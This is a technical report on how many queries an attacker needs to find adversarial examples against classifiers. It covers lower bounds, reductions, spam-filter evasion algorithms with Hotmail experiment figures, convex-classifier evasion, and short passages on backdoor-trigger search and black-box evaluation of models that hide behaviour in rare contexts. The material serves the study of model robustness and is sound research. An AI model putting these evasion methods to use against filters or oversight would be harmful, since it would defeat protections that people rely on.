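# Query limits on finding adversarial examples: definitions, lower bounds and reductions between attack problems

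## What a query-limited attack on a classifier is

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of road sign or files into harmless and malicious. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network classifies the second as a yield sign.

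To build such an input, an attacker has to know something about the classifier, and most research assumes one of two extremes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and read its predictions. Providers usually charge for these queries and set quotas, and a flood of strange inputs is easy to notice. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, formalized the question of how many queries an attacker needs to produce adversarial examples reliably, assuming the attacker has unlimited computing power but a fixed number of queries.

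### Finding a line with twenty queries

In one example, inputs are drawn at random from two parallel segments in the plane, each 100 units long, at heights 0 and 1. The true label is −1 on the lower segment and +1 on the upper one, and it changes at height 0.5 in the space between. A learning algorithm receives some labelled inputs and returns a straight line that separates them. This line might climb from height 0.05 at the left end to height 0.95 at the right. It would then classify every input on both segments correctly, but near each end it would pass within about 0.05 units of one of them.

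An attacker who may move each input by up to 0.32 wants to exploit this but does not know where the line is. Głuch and Urbanke point out that two binary searches will find the line in a task of this shape. At the left edge, the attacker queries the label at height 0.5, then at 0.25, halving the remaining range each time. Ten queries locate the crossing point to within a thousandth. Ten more do the same at the right edge, and the two points determine the line. The attacker then moves up every input on the lower segment that is less than 0.32 below the line, which is (0.32 − 0.05)/0.90 = 30% of that segment. Moving inputs down from the upper segment works the same way, so a classifier that made no mistakes now gets 30% of its inputs wrong.

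In a *query*, the attacker picks any input and learns only the label the classifier gives it, which is usually called hard-label access. The *error set* E(f) of a classifier f is the set of inputs on which f disagrees with the true labelling h. In the example, it consists of two thin wedges between the learned line and height 0.5. The *risk* is the probability that a random unperturbed input falls in the error set. Here it is zero because the wedges do not touch the segments.

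An *ε-perturbation* is a map p that moves every input by at most distance ε. The *adversarial risk* AR(f, ε) is the probability that a random input lies within distance ε of the error set. It is 0.30 in the example with ε = 0.32. For a given map p, AR(f, p) is the share of inputs that p moves into the error set. This share is at most AR(f, ε), and an attacker who knows f completely can reach that maximum by sending each input to an error within range wherever there is one.

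A classifier's adversarial risk can be much higher than its risk. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies inputs made of n random bits. For any task on these inputs, any classifier with risk 0.01 has an adversarial risk of about one half if the attacker may flip 1.17√n bits, which is 117 bits when n is 10,000. Theorems of this kind show that a great many inputs have errors close to them, but don't help an attacker find those errors.

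Papers also define success differently. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions by whether the new label f(x′) must differ from the classifier's label for the original input, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered input. Only the last guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the altered input. Głuch and Urbanke state their definition with the true label of the original, but their proofs use the error set, which belongs to the last definition. The two definitions agree as long as no allowed move changes the true label. They agree in the line example, since a move of 0.32 does not reach height 0.5. With ε = 0.6 they would disagree, because the attacker could move a lower input across the true boundary and claim a success against a classifier that labels every point in the plane correctly. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) openly accept this in *Black-box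 Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, because a loss that depends on the true label of the moved point is awkward for learning theory. The rest of this report uses the error-set definition, which is better for counting queries.

### The definition of query complexity

A *q-bounded adversary* is a deterministic attacker that makes at most q queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and then outputs an ε-perturbation. It can compute for any length of time between queries. Głuch and Urbanke remark that "function" would describe it as well as "algorithm".

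If the classifier were one fixed, known object, there would be nothing to ask about. The definition therefore treats it as the result of a random draw. A task T consists of a distribution D of inputs and the true labelling h. A learning algorithm ALG receives a training sample S of m inputs drawn from D, along with a string B of random bits (the random starting weights of a neural network, for instance), and produces the classifier f = ALG(S, B). The query complexity

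QC(ALG, T, m, ε, α, κ)

is then the smallest q for which some q-bounded adversary 𝒜 satisfies

Pr[ AR(f, 𝒜(f)) ≥ α · AR(f, ε) ] ≥ 1 − κ,

with the probability running over S and B. In words: it is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker, on all but a fraction κ of the classifiers that training might have produced, outputs a map reaching at least the share α of what a fully informed attacker could reach. The *approximation constant* α sets how good an attack has to be. The *error probability* κ sets how often it may fail. The basic version of the definition fixes α = 1/2 and κ = 0.01.

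Suppose every classifier that training could produce has adversarial risk 0.30. With α = 1/2 and κ = 0.01, the attacker must push 0.15 of all inputs into the error set on 99% of these classifiers. The attack may fail completely on the other 1%.

The attacker knows the input distribution, the true label of every point and the learning algorithm. It does not know the training sample or the learner's random bits, which is why it needs queries. If the sample leaked and the learner used no random bits, the attacker could run the learning algorithm on the sample and obtain an exact copy of the classifier. For each input x, it would then search the ball of radius ε around x for an error and move x there if it found one. This attack reaches the full adversarial risk with zero query complexity. If the learner does use random bits, an attacker with the leaked sample is still unsure which classifier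 it faces, and a defender can add random bits on purpose to create this uncertainty.

Giving the attacker so much knowledge is the cautious choice for lower bounds, because if an attacker with all this knowledge needs q queries, one that knows less needs at least as many. Upper bounds may not carry over to an attacker that knows less. The twenty-query attack, for example, depended on knowing that the classifier was a straight line.

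### One scale from black-box to white-box

Głuch and Urbanke use the number of queries, q, to place the two standard threat models, black-box and white-box access, at opposite ends of one scale. At q = 0 the attacker has only its background knowledge. With each query it learns something about the particular classifier, and as q grows without limit it comes to know the function exactly, which is as good as having the weights for finding errors. The query complexity is the smallest q at which an attacker does nearly as well as one with white-box access.

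This definition does not exactly match everyday usage. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers who know nothing about how the model was made, and uses "gray-box" for those with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. The attacker at q = 0 is already gray-box by that standard.

In earlier, more practical work, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) distinguished attackers with a limited number of queries from attackers who see only part of the classifier's output or only its labels. Their paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, describes attacks that fooled a commercial image classifier, the Google Cloud Vision API, under such restrictions. They were designing attacks that work, whereas a lower bound on query complexity has to hold against every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of.

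### Hidden pockets and the attack that asks nothing

The learning algorithm matters to the attack only through the distribution of error sets it produces. The attacker knows h, so learning the label f(x) is the same as learning whether x lies in the error set E(f). Success depends only on how much probability the map p carries into E(f), compared with how much lies within ε of E(f). A *distributional attack problem* is the task of attacking a classifier whose error set is drawn at random from a distribution the attacker knows. One can specify this distribution directly, without saying which learner would produce it.

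In a small example, a tight cluster holds 30% of all inputs. Four separate pockets of space lie to its north, south, east and west, each within distance ε of every input in the cluster. No inputs occur in the pockets. The classifier is wrong on one pocket, chosen with equal probability from the four, and right everywhere else. Its risk is therefore zero and its adversarial risk is 0.30, whichever pocket it is wrong on.

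A *zero-query attack* is an ε-perturbation chosen without querying the classifier. The attacker could send the whole cluster north, which achieves a risk of 0.30 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Or it could send a quarter of the cluster to each pocket, which guarantees 0.075, a quarter of the adversarial risk, whichever pocket is the bad one. The problem is therefore trivial for α ≤ 1/4.

For α = 1/2 the even split falls short. Sending half the cluster north and half south succeeds on only two of the four classifiers. One query helps a little. If the attacker asks about a point in the north pocket and gets the true label back, three pockets remain, and no map can send half the cluster to each of three places. After a second query two pockets remain in the worst case, and half the cluster can go to each. The query complexity at κ = 0.01 is two. Here is the same count for other settings:

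| α | κ = 0.01 | κ = 0.25 | κ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The pattern in the top row is general. Suppose some fixed map reaches a share s of the adversarial risk on at least a fraction 1 − κ of the classifiers. Then for every α up to s, an attacker can simply output that map, so the query complexity is zero. A lower bound can be nontrivial only when α exceeds the largest share attainable without queries, which is easy to forget when reading a result that holds "for some α close to 1".

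The line example illustrates this, because its twenty queries were unnecessary. The attacker could have moved every lower input straight up by 0.32 and every upper input straight down by 0.32 without making any queries. A lower input moved this way ends up in the error set exactly when the line passes less than 0.32 above it, and those are the inputs that were already vulnerable. (The slope of the line introduces a correction, but it is negligible over 100 units.) The map reaches practically the whole 0.30 and would do as well against nearly any other separating line. Binary search does recover the classifier, but the attack didn't require that.

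Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, give the corresponding exact condition for a related problem, the search for a backdoor trigger. A trigger is a pattern that, when pasted onto almost any image, makes a tampered classifier return one particular label. A searcher that must never fail can stop querying as soon as a single trigger works for every classifier consistent with the answers so far. It needs no queries if one trigger works for the whole family. Identifying the classifier is enough to find a trigger, but often unnecessary. Głuch and Urbanke's condition is looser, since one map has to work for only a fraction 1 − κ of the possibilities.

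### Why the attacker outputs a map

A q-bounded adversary outputs a rule for altering every possible input, and must fix the rule before it learns which inputs will arrive. Most people instead picture an attack on a single input, such as a photograph altered until the classifier fails.

Głuch and Urbanke took this from the way substitute-model attacks work. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, seeing only its labels. In one run, they drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, asked for their labels and trained their own network on them. They then nudged each image in directions that changed their network's output, asked for labels on the new images and retrained. Each round doubled the number of images, which reached 6,400 after six rounds. The substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but they used it to compute small alterations to 10,000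 test images, and MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. In a second run, which started from 150 real test images, it misclassified 84.24%.

In this attack, the attacker uses queries to build a substitute for the target, and finishes querying before altering any digits. The attacker can then alter any number of them without querying the target again. In the first run, the altered images already outnumbered the labelled ones.

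Ilyas and colleagues instead count queries per image. Their query-limited attacker has a budget L for each image, which *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes as the number of queries within which it must bring about one targeted misclassification. Many label-only attacks on trained networks are of this kind, as is an older theory of evading a classifier from one given starting point at close to the lowest possible cost. Neither count determines the other, as a larger version of the pocket problem shows. Replace the single cluster with 1,000 equal clusters, each with its own four pockets, one of them bad and chosen independently. Three queries always suffice to attack one given input. But suppose the attacker must produce a map with α = 0.9. In any cluster it never queried, the map sends on average a quarter of the inputs to the bad pocket, whatever the attacker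 does. To reach 90% of the adversarial risk on 99% of classifiers, the map's expected share over all clusters must be at least 0.891, so the attacker must query at least 855 of the 1,000 clusters.

Ashtiani and colleagues take an approach between these two, in which the query complexity depends on the number of points under attack. They also require a "perfect" adversary, which finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, while Głuch and Urbanke require success in only a share of those cases.

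That share is relative. Hwang and Seok instead measure success in absolute terms: a trigger counts if it works on at least a set fraction of images, 0.9 in their experiments. Their search must also succeed with the required probability on every classifier in a known family, whereas Głuch and Urbanke only ask for success on most random draws. Both choices have drawbacks. If an attacker must push an absolute share of 0.15 of all inputs into the error set and the classifier has adversarial risk 0.10, no number of queries is enough, and the query complexity depends more on the classifier's robustness than on the difficulty of finding errors. A relative target would adjust to 0.05, which is still attainable.

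The relative measure is misleading when the adversarial risk is zero. Głuch and Urbanke consider a support vector machine, a learner that places its line as far as possible from both classes. On the two segments, with enough training data, that line runs along the middle. If the attacker may move inputs by only a tenth of the gap, the adversarial risk is zero. Any map then reaches half of that risk, so the query complexity is also zero. A query complexity of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the adversarial risk, since the classifier could be one that anybody can attack or one that nobody can.

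### Which way a reduction carries hardness

It is hard to prove directly that no attacker can succeed with few queries when the error sets are complicated, so it is often easier to compare two problems. A *reduction from A to B* is a procedure that turns any attacker for A into an attacker for B. If B is known to be hard, such a reduction shows that A is hard too, since an attacker that needs few queries for A would yield one that needs few queries for B. Głuch and Urbanke use the term in this sense, for example when they reduce a problem with many hidden error regions to a problem with one. Textbooks on computational complexity usually call this reducing B to A, so it helps to check which problem's attacker a proof starts with.

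In the pockets example, let B be the original problem with one cluster, and let A have two such clusters, each holding 30% of inputs and each with its own randomly chosen bad pocket. Suppose an attacker for A succeeds with q queries at α = 0.9 and κ = 0.01. Someone facing B can invent a second cluster, pick a bad pocket for it at random, and run the attacker for A. They answer its queries about the invented cluster themselves, which uses no real queries, and pass its queries about the real cluster to the real classifier. The attacker for A cannot distinguish this from a genuine instance of its problem, so with probability 0.99 its map carries at least 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 of the probability into the two bad pockets. The invented cluster accounts for at most 0.30 of that, so the real cluster accounts for at least 0.24, which is 0.8 of that cluster's 0.30.

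So an attacker for A at α = 0.9 becomes an attacker for B at α = 0.8, with the same κ and no additional queries. By the argument behind the bottom row of the table, B needs three queries at κ = 0.01 for any α above 1/2, so A needs at least three, though it actually needs six. Reductions often weaken the bound like this, in the query count or in α and κ. A reduction that lowers α below the zero-query share of B proves nothing.

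The definition asks for a deterministic attacker, but the procedure picked a pocket at random. Averaged over the four possible picks, the success probability is at least 0.99, so at least one pick does that well, and the attacker can use it every time. The same averaging works for any randomized attacker, so allowing randomness changes nothing, provided the success probability is taken over both the attacker's random choices and the random classifier. Głuch and Urbanke say only that they believe randomness would not change their results in a fundamental way.

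## Linear and convex classifiers: finding a near-cheapest evasion

The first model that counted an attacker's queries came from spam filtering. A spammer has a message that a filter rejects, can send test messages to an account behind the same filter, and wants to get some version through with as few changes as possible. Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized this problem in *Adversarial Learning* as adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE). It involves one fixed filter and one message, with no random classifier or distribution of inputs.

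The attacker starts with one instance that the classifier accepts as harmless and one that it rejects as malicious. It also has an ideal instance t, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch, and a cost function

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − tᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The minimum cost is the lowest cost of any accepted instance. A family of classifiers is *ACRE k-learnable* if some algorithm, for every classifier in the family and every cost function of the given type, finds an accepted instance costing at most k times the minimum. The number of queries has to be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting instances.

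Some families of classifiers require exponentially many queries under this definition. Suppose the features are n yes-or-no values and the classifier accepts exactly two instances. The attacker knows one of them, and the other has a much lower adversarial cost. Every other query returns "rejected", so the attacker can only guess among about 2ⁿ possibilities.

### One feature is enough against a linear classifier

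A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and rejects the instance if the total exceeds a threshold. Let aᵢ be the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Suppose the ideal message is 12 over the threshold and has three features with weights 2, 1 and 6 and unit costs 1, 1 and 4. Changing only the first feature takes 6 units and costs 6. Changing only the second takes 12 units and costs 12. The third has the largest weight and needs only 2 units, but changing it costs 8. No combination costs less than 6, because changing the first feature lowers the total by 2 per unit of cost, compared with 1 for the second and 1.5 for the third. The cheapest evasion of a linear classifier therefore changes only the feature with the highest ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ.

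The attacker doesn't know the weights, so Lowd and Meek's algorithm measures them:

1. Start from the rejected instance and change its features one by one to match the accepted instance. The label flips within n queries, and the feature that flipped it has a nonzero weight. Call the size of that weight 1, since rescaling all the weights and the threshold changes no labels.
2. Use binary search along this feature to find an accepted instance right at the boundary, then move one more unit into the accepted side. The total is now about 1 below the threshold.
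3. From there, change each other feature on its own, in growing steps, until the label flips, and narrow down the crossing point by binary search. A feature that needs a change of s to cross has a weight of about 1/s.
4. Pick the feature with the best ratio and run one last line search along it, starting from the ideal instance.

For any k > 1, this method finds an evasion that costs at most k times the minimum. The number of queries per feature grows only logarithmically with the precision and the ratios between weights.

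### Yes-or-no features and a real spam filter

Line search needs features that vary continuously, but many spam filters record only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that with such binary features, it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature can ever change the label. This result limits computing time, so it would not by itself stop an attacker with unlimited computing power. They also found an efficient algorithm for k = 2 that avoids the problem, provided that every change costs the same.

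The algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal one. It then tries to remove one difference, or to replace two differences with a new one, and keeps any modification that leaves the message accepted. It stops when no such modification remains.

To see where the factor 2 comes from, suppose the algorithm stopped at five changes when two other changes would have been enough, and let G be the amount by which the ideal message exceeds the threshold. The two changes together lower the total by at least G, so the better one lowers it by at least G/2. Any four of the five changes lower the total by less than G, or the algorithm would have undone the fifth. Four of the changes make two pairs, and at least one pair lowers the total by less than G/2. Swapping that pair for the better change would keep the message accepted with four changes. The algorithm would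 have tried that swap, so it can't have stopped at five.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. The simulated attacker could change only the words on a list of either 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words or 1,000 random words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

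| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost ÷ minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
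| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, compared with the guaranteed factor of 2. The table leaves out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that mattered. The query counts are polynomial, but 261,000 test messages is a large number to send to get one advertisement through. A shorter word list cut the queries about tenfold and raised the cost of the evasion somewhat.

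### Multi-line search

In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the problem to classifiers whose accepted or rejected set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Both sets of a linear classifier are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere has a convex accepted set, and a filter that rejects only what meets several linear conditions at once has a convex rejected set. Nelson and colleagues call the task *near-optimal evasion* because their algorithms never reconstruct the classifier. They write the approximation factor as 1 + ε, but this report uses k to avoid confusion with the ε of an ε-perturbation.

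When the rejected set is convex and the D features are continuous, the instances that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal instance. The diamond has 2D corners, two per feature, and each corner changes only that feature. If the classifier rejects every corner, then by convexity it rejects the whole diamond, so no evasion costs less than C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion of cost C. At most 2D queries therefore determine which side of C the minimum cost lies on. *Multi-line search* repeats this test in a binary search over C.

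Suppose D = 100, the attacker knows that the minimum cost lies between 1 and 100, and k = 1.1. It first tries C = 10, the geometric mean, then about 3.2 or 31.6, and so on. After six rounds the upper bound is only 1.07 times the lower one. In general the search takes

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂ k )⌉

rounds, where C⁻ and C⁺ are the initial upper and lower bounds on the minimum cost. The total is at most 2DL queries, or 1,200 in this example. The attacker can often do better, because once the classifier accepts some corner at cost C, convexity rules out cheaper evasions in every direction it rejected at C.

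A refined version searches one direction for about √L steps before checking the others, which reduces the number of queries to the order of L + √L·D. The guarantee improves only when L is fairly large. With L = 6 and D = 100, it is 1,406 queries, which is worse than the plain version's guarantee. Nelson and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs at least D and at least L queries in the worst case. *Classifier Evasion* lists the remaining gap as an open problem.

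A convex accepted set is harder, because it may touch the diamond in the middle of a face and miss every corner. Nelson and colleagues use a random-walk algorithm by Bertsimas and Vempala. The attacker draws random points from the accepted set by walking inside it and querying at each step. If none of the points is close enough to the ideal instance, the attacker cuts the set through the average of the sample and keeps the side facing the ideal instance. With high probability, each cut removes at least about a third of the volume, so the attacker soon finds a close enough point or can conclude that there probably is none. The procedure takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

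Later work on convex optimization needs far fewer queries. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) gives an algorithm that minimizes a convex function over a convex set known only through queries, using about D² queries. This covers evading a classifier whose accepted set is convex, if the attacker knows some small ball inside the set. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (Vempala, 2026) proves that even randomized algorithms need on the order of D²/log² D queries when the objective is linear. An attacker minimizes a distance rather than a linear function, so this bound doesn't directly apply to evasion, but it makes an attack with far fewer than D² queries look unlikely.

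### Evading a classifier without learning its boundary

Reconstructing a convex set takes far more queries than finding a near-cheapest evasion. Rademacher and Goyal (2009) proved in *Learning convex bodies is hard* that learning a convex body in D dimensions from random points inside it takes a number of samples exponential in √D, and that this remains true even if the learner can also query points of its choice. *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) gives a similar bound for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. After s queries, a learner's expected error is still at least 1/2 minus a term of order log s · √(log D)/√D, so when D is large, a learner limited to polynomially many queries does barely better than guessing.

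The attacker can avoid making this many queries because it needs only one point. As in Hwang and Seok's search for backdoor triggers, it can stop once it finds an instance that works against every classifier still consistent with the answers, however much their boundaries differ elsewhere.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, object that reverse engineering is easy in practice. If the defender could learn the classifier efficiently from labelled data, the attacker can run the same learning algorithm on the classifier's own labels and get an accurate copy. The proof is correct, but it only shows that the copy is accurate on typical inputs. In the previous section's two-segment example, the true labelling agrees with the learned line on every input that occurs, so by this measure the attacker has a perfect copy before making any queries.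 But the attacker still doesn't know where the line runs between the segments, and needs to know this to find a near-cheapest evasion.

### How the cost norm decides the count

The results so far on convex rejected sets use an ℓ1 cost, which adds up the changes to the separate features. In a longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010, journal version 2012), Nelson and colleagues considered the general ℓp cost, (Σ |xᵢ − tᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). With p = 2 this is straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any one feature.

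If the accepted set is convex, the random-walk algorithm is polynomial for every p ≥ 1. For a convex rejected set, the count depends on both p and k:

- For p ≤ 1, multi-line search needs at most 2DL queries for any k above 1.
- For p > 1 and 1 < k < 2^((p−1)/p), every algorithm needs at least c^D queries in the worst case, where c > 1 depends on p and k. For p = ∞ the range is 1 < k < 2.
- For p = 2 and any k between 1 and C⁻/C⁺, every algorithm needs at least (k²/(k²−1))^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case.
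- For p > 1 and k > D^((p−1)/p), or k > D when p = ∞, searching along the 2D feature directions is enough again.

So ℓ1 is the only one of these costs with a known polynomial algorithm for both kinds of convexity at every k above 1. For p > 1 other than 2, Nelson and colleagues leave open the values of k between the range that requires exponentially many queries and the range where polynomially many are enough.

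The proof for p = 2 shows why roundness matters. It uses a classifier that rejects exactly the instances at distance less than C⁻ from the ideal one. After some queries, the attacker knows that the rejected set contains the convex hull of the rejected points (the smallest convex set containing them all), but it may contain nothing else. If some direction makes an angle of more than arccos(1/k) with every queried point, the hull may end at a distance below C⁻/k in that direction. Any evasion the attacker has found would then be more than k times as far away as the nearest one. The attacker must therefore cover the whole sphere of directions with caps of that angle, which is about 25° for k = 1.1. In high dimensions each cap covers a tiny share of the sphere, so this takes many queries. The ℓ1 diamond avoids this problem because it is the hull of just 2D points, two for each of the D dimensions.

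With D = 100 and a minimum cost known to lie between 1 and 100, as before, the two costs compare as follows for a convex rejected set:

| Factor k | ℓ1 cost: queries that suffice | ℓ2 cost: queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,200 | at least 1.9 × 10³⁷ |
| 1.5 | 800 | at least 3.2 × 10¹² |
| 2 | 600 | at least 1.3 million |
| 3 | 600 | at least 321 |
| 5 | 400 | at least 100 |

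The last entry comes from the general lower bound of D queries, which is stronger there. At a fixed D, accepting a worse approximation greatly reduces the number of queries an ℓ2 attacker needs, and at k = 11 the 1,200-query search works for ℓ2 as well. But for any fixed k, the number of queries grows exponentially with D. With 1,000 features, an attacker who accepts k = 3 needs at least 3 × 10²⁵ queries.

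### Every classifier, or most of them

Near-optimal evasion requires success against every classifier in the family, with no error probability κ to allow for exceptions, although the random-walk algorithm may fail because of its own random choices. This makes the upper bounds strong, since 1,200 queries are enough against any convex classifier. It also makes the lower bounds weaker evidence of security. The figure of 10³⁷ depends on a rejected set that is perfectly round and centred on the attacker's ideal instance, and a training algorithm might never produce such a classifier. Głuch and Urbanke's lower bounds, by contrast, have to hold for classifiers drawn at random from those that training produces.

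The approximation factors also differ, because k here compares the cost of one evasion with the minimum, while α is a share of the adversarial risk. Suppose an attacker runs a search with factor k on every input, but may move each one by at most ε. The attack is sure to succeed on inputs whose minimum cost is at most ε/k, and may fail on those between ε/k and ε. If the minimum costs of the vulnerable inputs are spread evenly from 0 to ε, success is guaranteed on half of them with k = 2 and on 91% with k = 1.1. If they all lie just below ε, success is not guaranteed on any of them, even with k = 1.1.

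In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues suggested a variant closer to the distributional model, in which the attacker knows the training algorithm and has samples from the data distribution. Such an attacker could train its own classifier, study it offline and use it to guide the search. They left open how many queries this would save.

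## How uncertainty about a classifier forces an attacker to ask questions

A zero-query attack works only if the classifiers that training might produce share weaknesses. If every ε-perturbation works against only a tiny fraction of them, the attacker needs many candidate ε-perturbations and has to query the classifier to find one that works. Theorem 1 of Głuch and Urbanke uses this observation to derive a lower bound on the number of queries.

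Take a fixed ε-perturbation p. Over the random training sample and the learner's random bits, it has some probability of reaching the share α of the adversarial risk. Let s be the largest such probability that any ε-perturbation attains, which is also the success rate of the best zero-query attack. Then every attacker that succeeds with probability at least 1 − κ needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

queries.

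### The attacker as a tree

A deterministic attacker always starts with the same query, because it has no information yet. Its second query depends on the first answer, so there are at most two possible second queries, four possible third queries, and so on. The attack is therefore a binary tree with at most 2^q leaves after q answers, and the attacker outputs one fixed ε-perturbation at each leaf. Unlimited computing power helps the attacker design the tree, but q answers still allow at most 2^q different outputs.

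The lower bound follows by counting. Whenever the attacker beats a classifier, so does at least one of the maps at the leaves. Each map does so with probability at most s, so the probability that any of them does is at most 2^q · s. Therefore 1 − κ ≤ 2^q · s, and taking logarithms gives the theorem. The argument doesn't use geometry or any details of how the learner works.

Głuch and Urbanke prove the same inequality with entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a random outcome. Let W be the leaf the attacker reaches, restricted to the classifiers it beats. Each leaf has probability at most s/(1 − κ), so the entropy of W is at least log₂((1 − κ)/s). Determining W with yes-or-no questions takes at least that many questions on average, and the attacker's queries determine W. This proof is longer than counting leaves but shows slightly more, because even an attacker that usually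 stops early and occasionally asks many questions needs at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries on average over the classifiers it beats.

### What moves the bound

Suppose that no single map succeeds on more than a fraction s = 2⁻⁵⁰ of the classifiers. If the attacker may fail on 1% of them (κ = 0.01), the theorem gives a lower bound of 49.99, so the attacker needs at least 50 queries. If it may fail on 99% (κ = 0.99), the bound is 43.4, so it still needs at least 44. Requiring just one success in a hundred therefore lowers the bound by only about log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 queries.

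The approximation constant α affects the bound only through s. A higher α makes success harder for every fixed map, so s falls and the bound rises.

Randomness in the decision boundary hinders an attacker only if it affects which ε-perturbation works. Głuch and Urbanke sum up their results in a looser rule of thumb, that the higher the entropy of the boundary, the better. But if the classifier with four pockets, one of them bad, also had 1,000 places that no input can reach, and training labelled each by a coin toss, the boundary would gain 1,000 bits of entropy while s and the attack stayed the same. The learned line between two segments can likewise lie in countless positions, yet attacking it takes no queries. Głuch and Urbanke show that the randomness does affect which perturbation works for nearest-neighbour classification and for a hidden error region on a sphere. In the first case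 s shrinks exponentially with the sample size, and in the second with the dimension.

### Longer answers and attackers that toss coins

The counting proof extends to other kinds of answer. If the classifier returns one of L labels, the tree has at most L^q leaves, so the bound becomes log₂((1 − κ)/s) divided by log₂ L. With s = 2⁻⁵⁰ and κ = 0.01, going from two labels to 1,000 lowers the bound from 50 queries to 6. If the classifier returns a b-bit score, the divisor is b, so a single 32-bit score per query lowers the bound to 2. A classifier that returns 32-bit scores for all 1,000 labels could in principle reveal everything the attacker needs in one answer. These are lower bounds, though, and real scores may carry much less usable information than their length allows.

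The theorem also covers randomized attackers, because some outcome of their coin tosses does at least as well as the average, and fixing that outcome leaves a single tree. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar step, Yao's minimax principle, for evaluators that look for behaviour a model shows only in a rare hidden context. A limit on how well deterministic evaluators can do against a randomly chosen model also limits how well a randomized evaluator can do in the worst case.

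### When an answer carries much less than one bit

Theorem 1 assumes that every query gives a full bit of information, which can be far more than the attacker learns. Suppose N pockets surround the cluster, one of them bad, and set α = 0.9 and κ = 0.01. A fixed map can then succeed against only one possible classifier, so s = 1/N. But a query about a pocket almost always finds no error, which rules out only that pocket. After q such queries and a final guess, the attacker has succeeded with probability (q + 1)/N.

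| Pockets | Theorem 1 | Queries actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 64 | 6 | 63 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,013 |

A union bound works better for such problems. If each query touches the hidden part with probability at most p, then m queries touch it with probability at most mp, so a reliable search needs on the order of 1/p queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses this kind of bound, and the resulting limit for adaptive evaluators stays above zero until m reaches 1/p.

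One can also measure how much each answer reveals. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, do this for attacks on large language models. They let Z be everything the attacker sees in one reply and T the hidden property it wants to learn. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the uncertainty about T. They assume that each reply depends only on the query, on T and on fresh noise unrelated to T or to earlier exchanges. Their main theorem states that reaching an error probability e takes at least

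log₂(1/e) / I_max

queries, where I_max is the largest leak that any single query can cause.

As stated, this theorem has a simple counterexample. If T is one fair bit and a noiseless reply reveals it, then I_max = 1 and one query brings the error to zero, but for e = 0.001 the formula gives a minimum of ten queries. The proof misapplies Fano's inequality, which relates error to remaining uncertainty. The inequality implies that the replies must leak, in total, at least the entropy of T minus a term that depends on the error, but the proof replaces that whole difference with log₂(1/e). A dependence on log(1/e) does make sense when replies are noisy, because each reply is then weak evidence and the attacker has to collect many.

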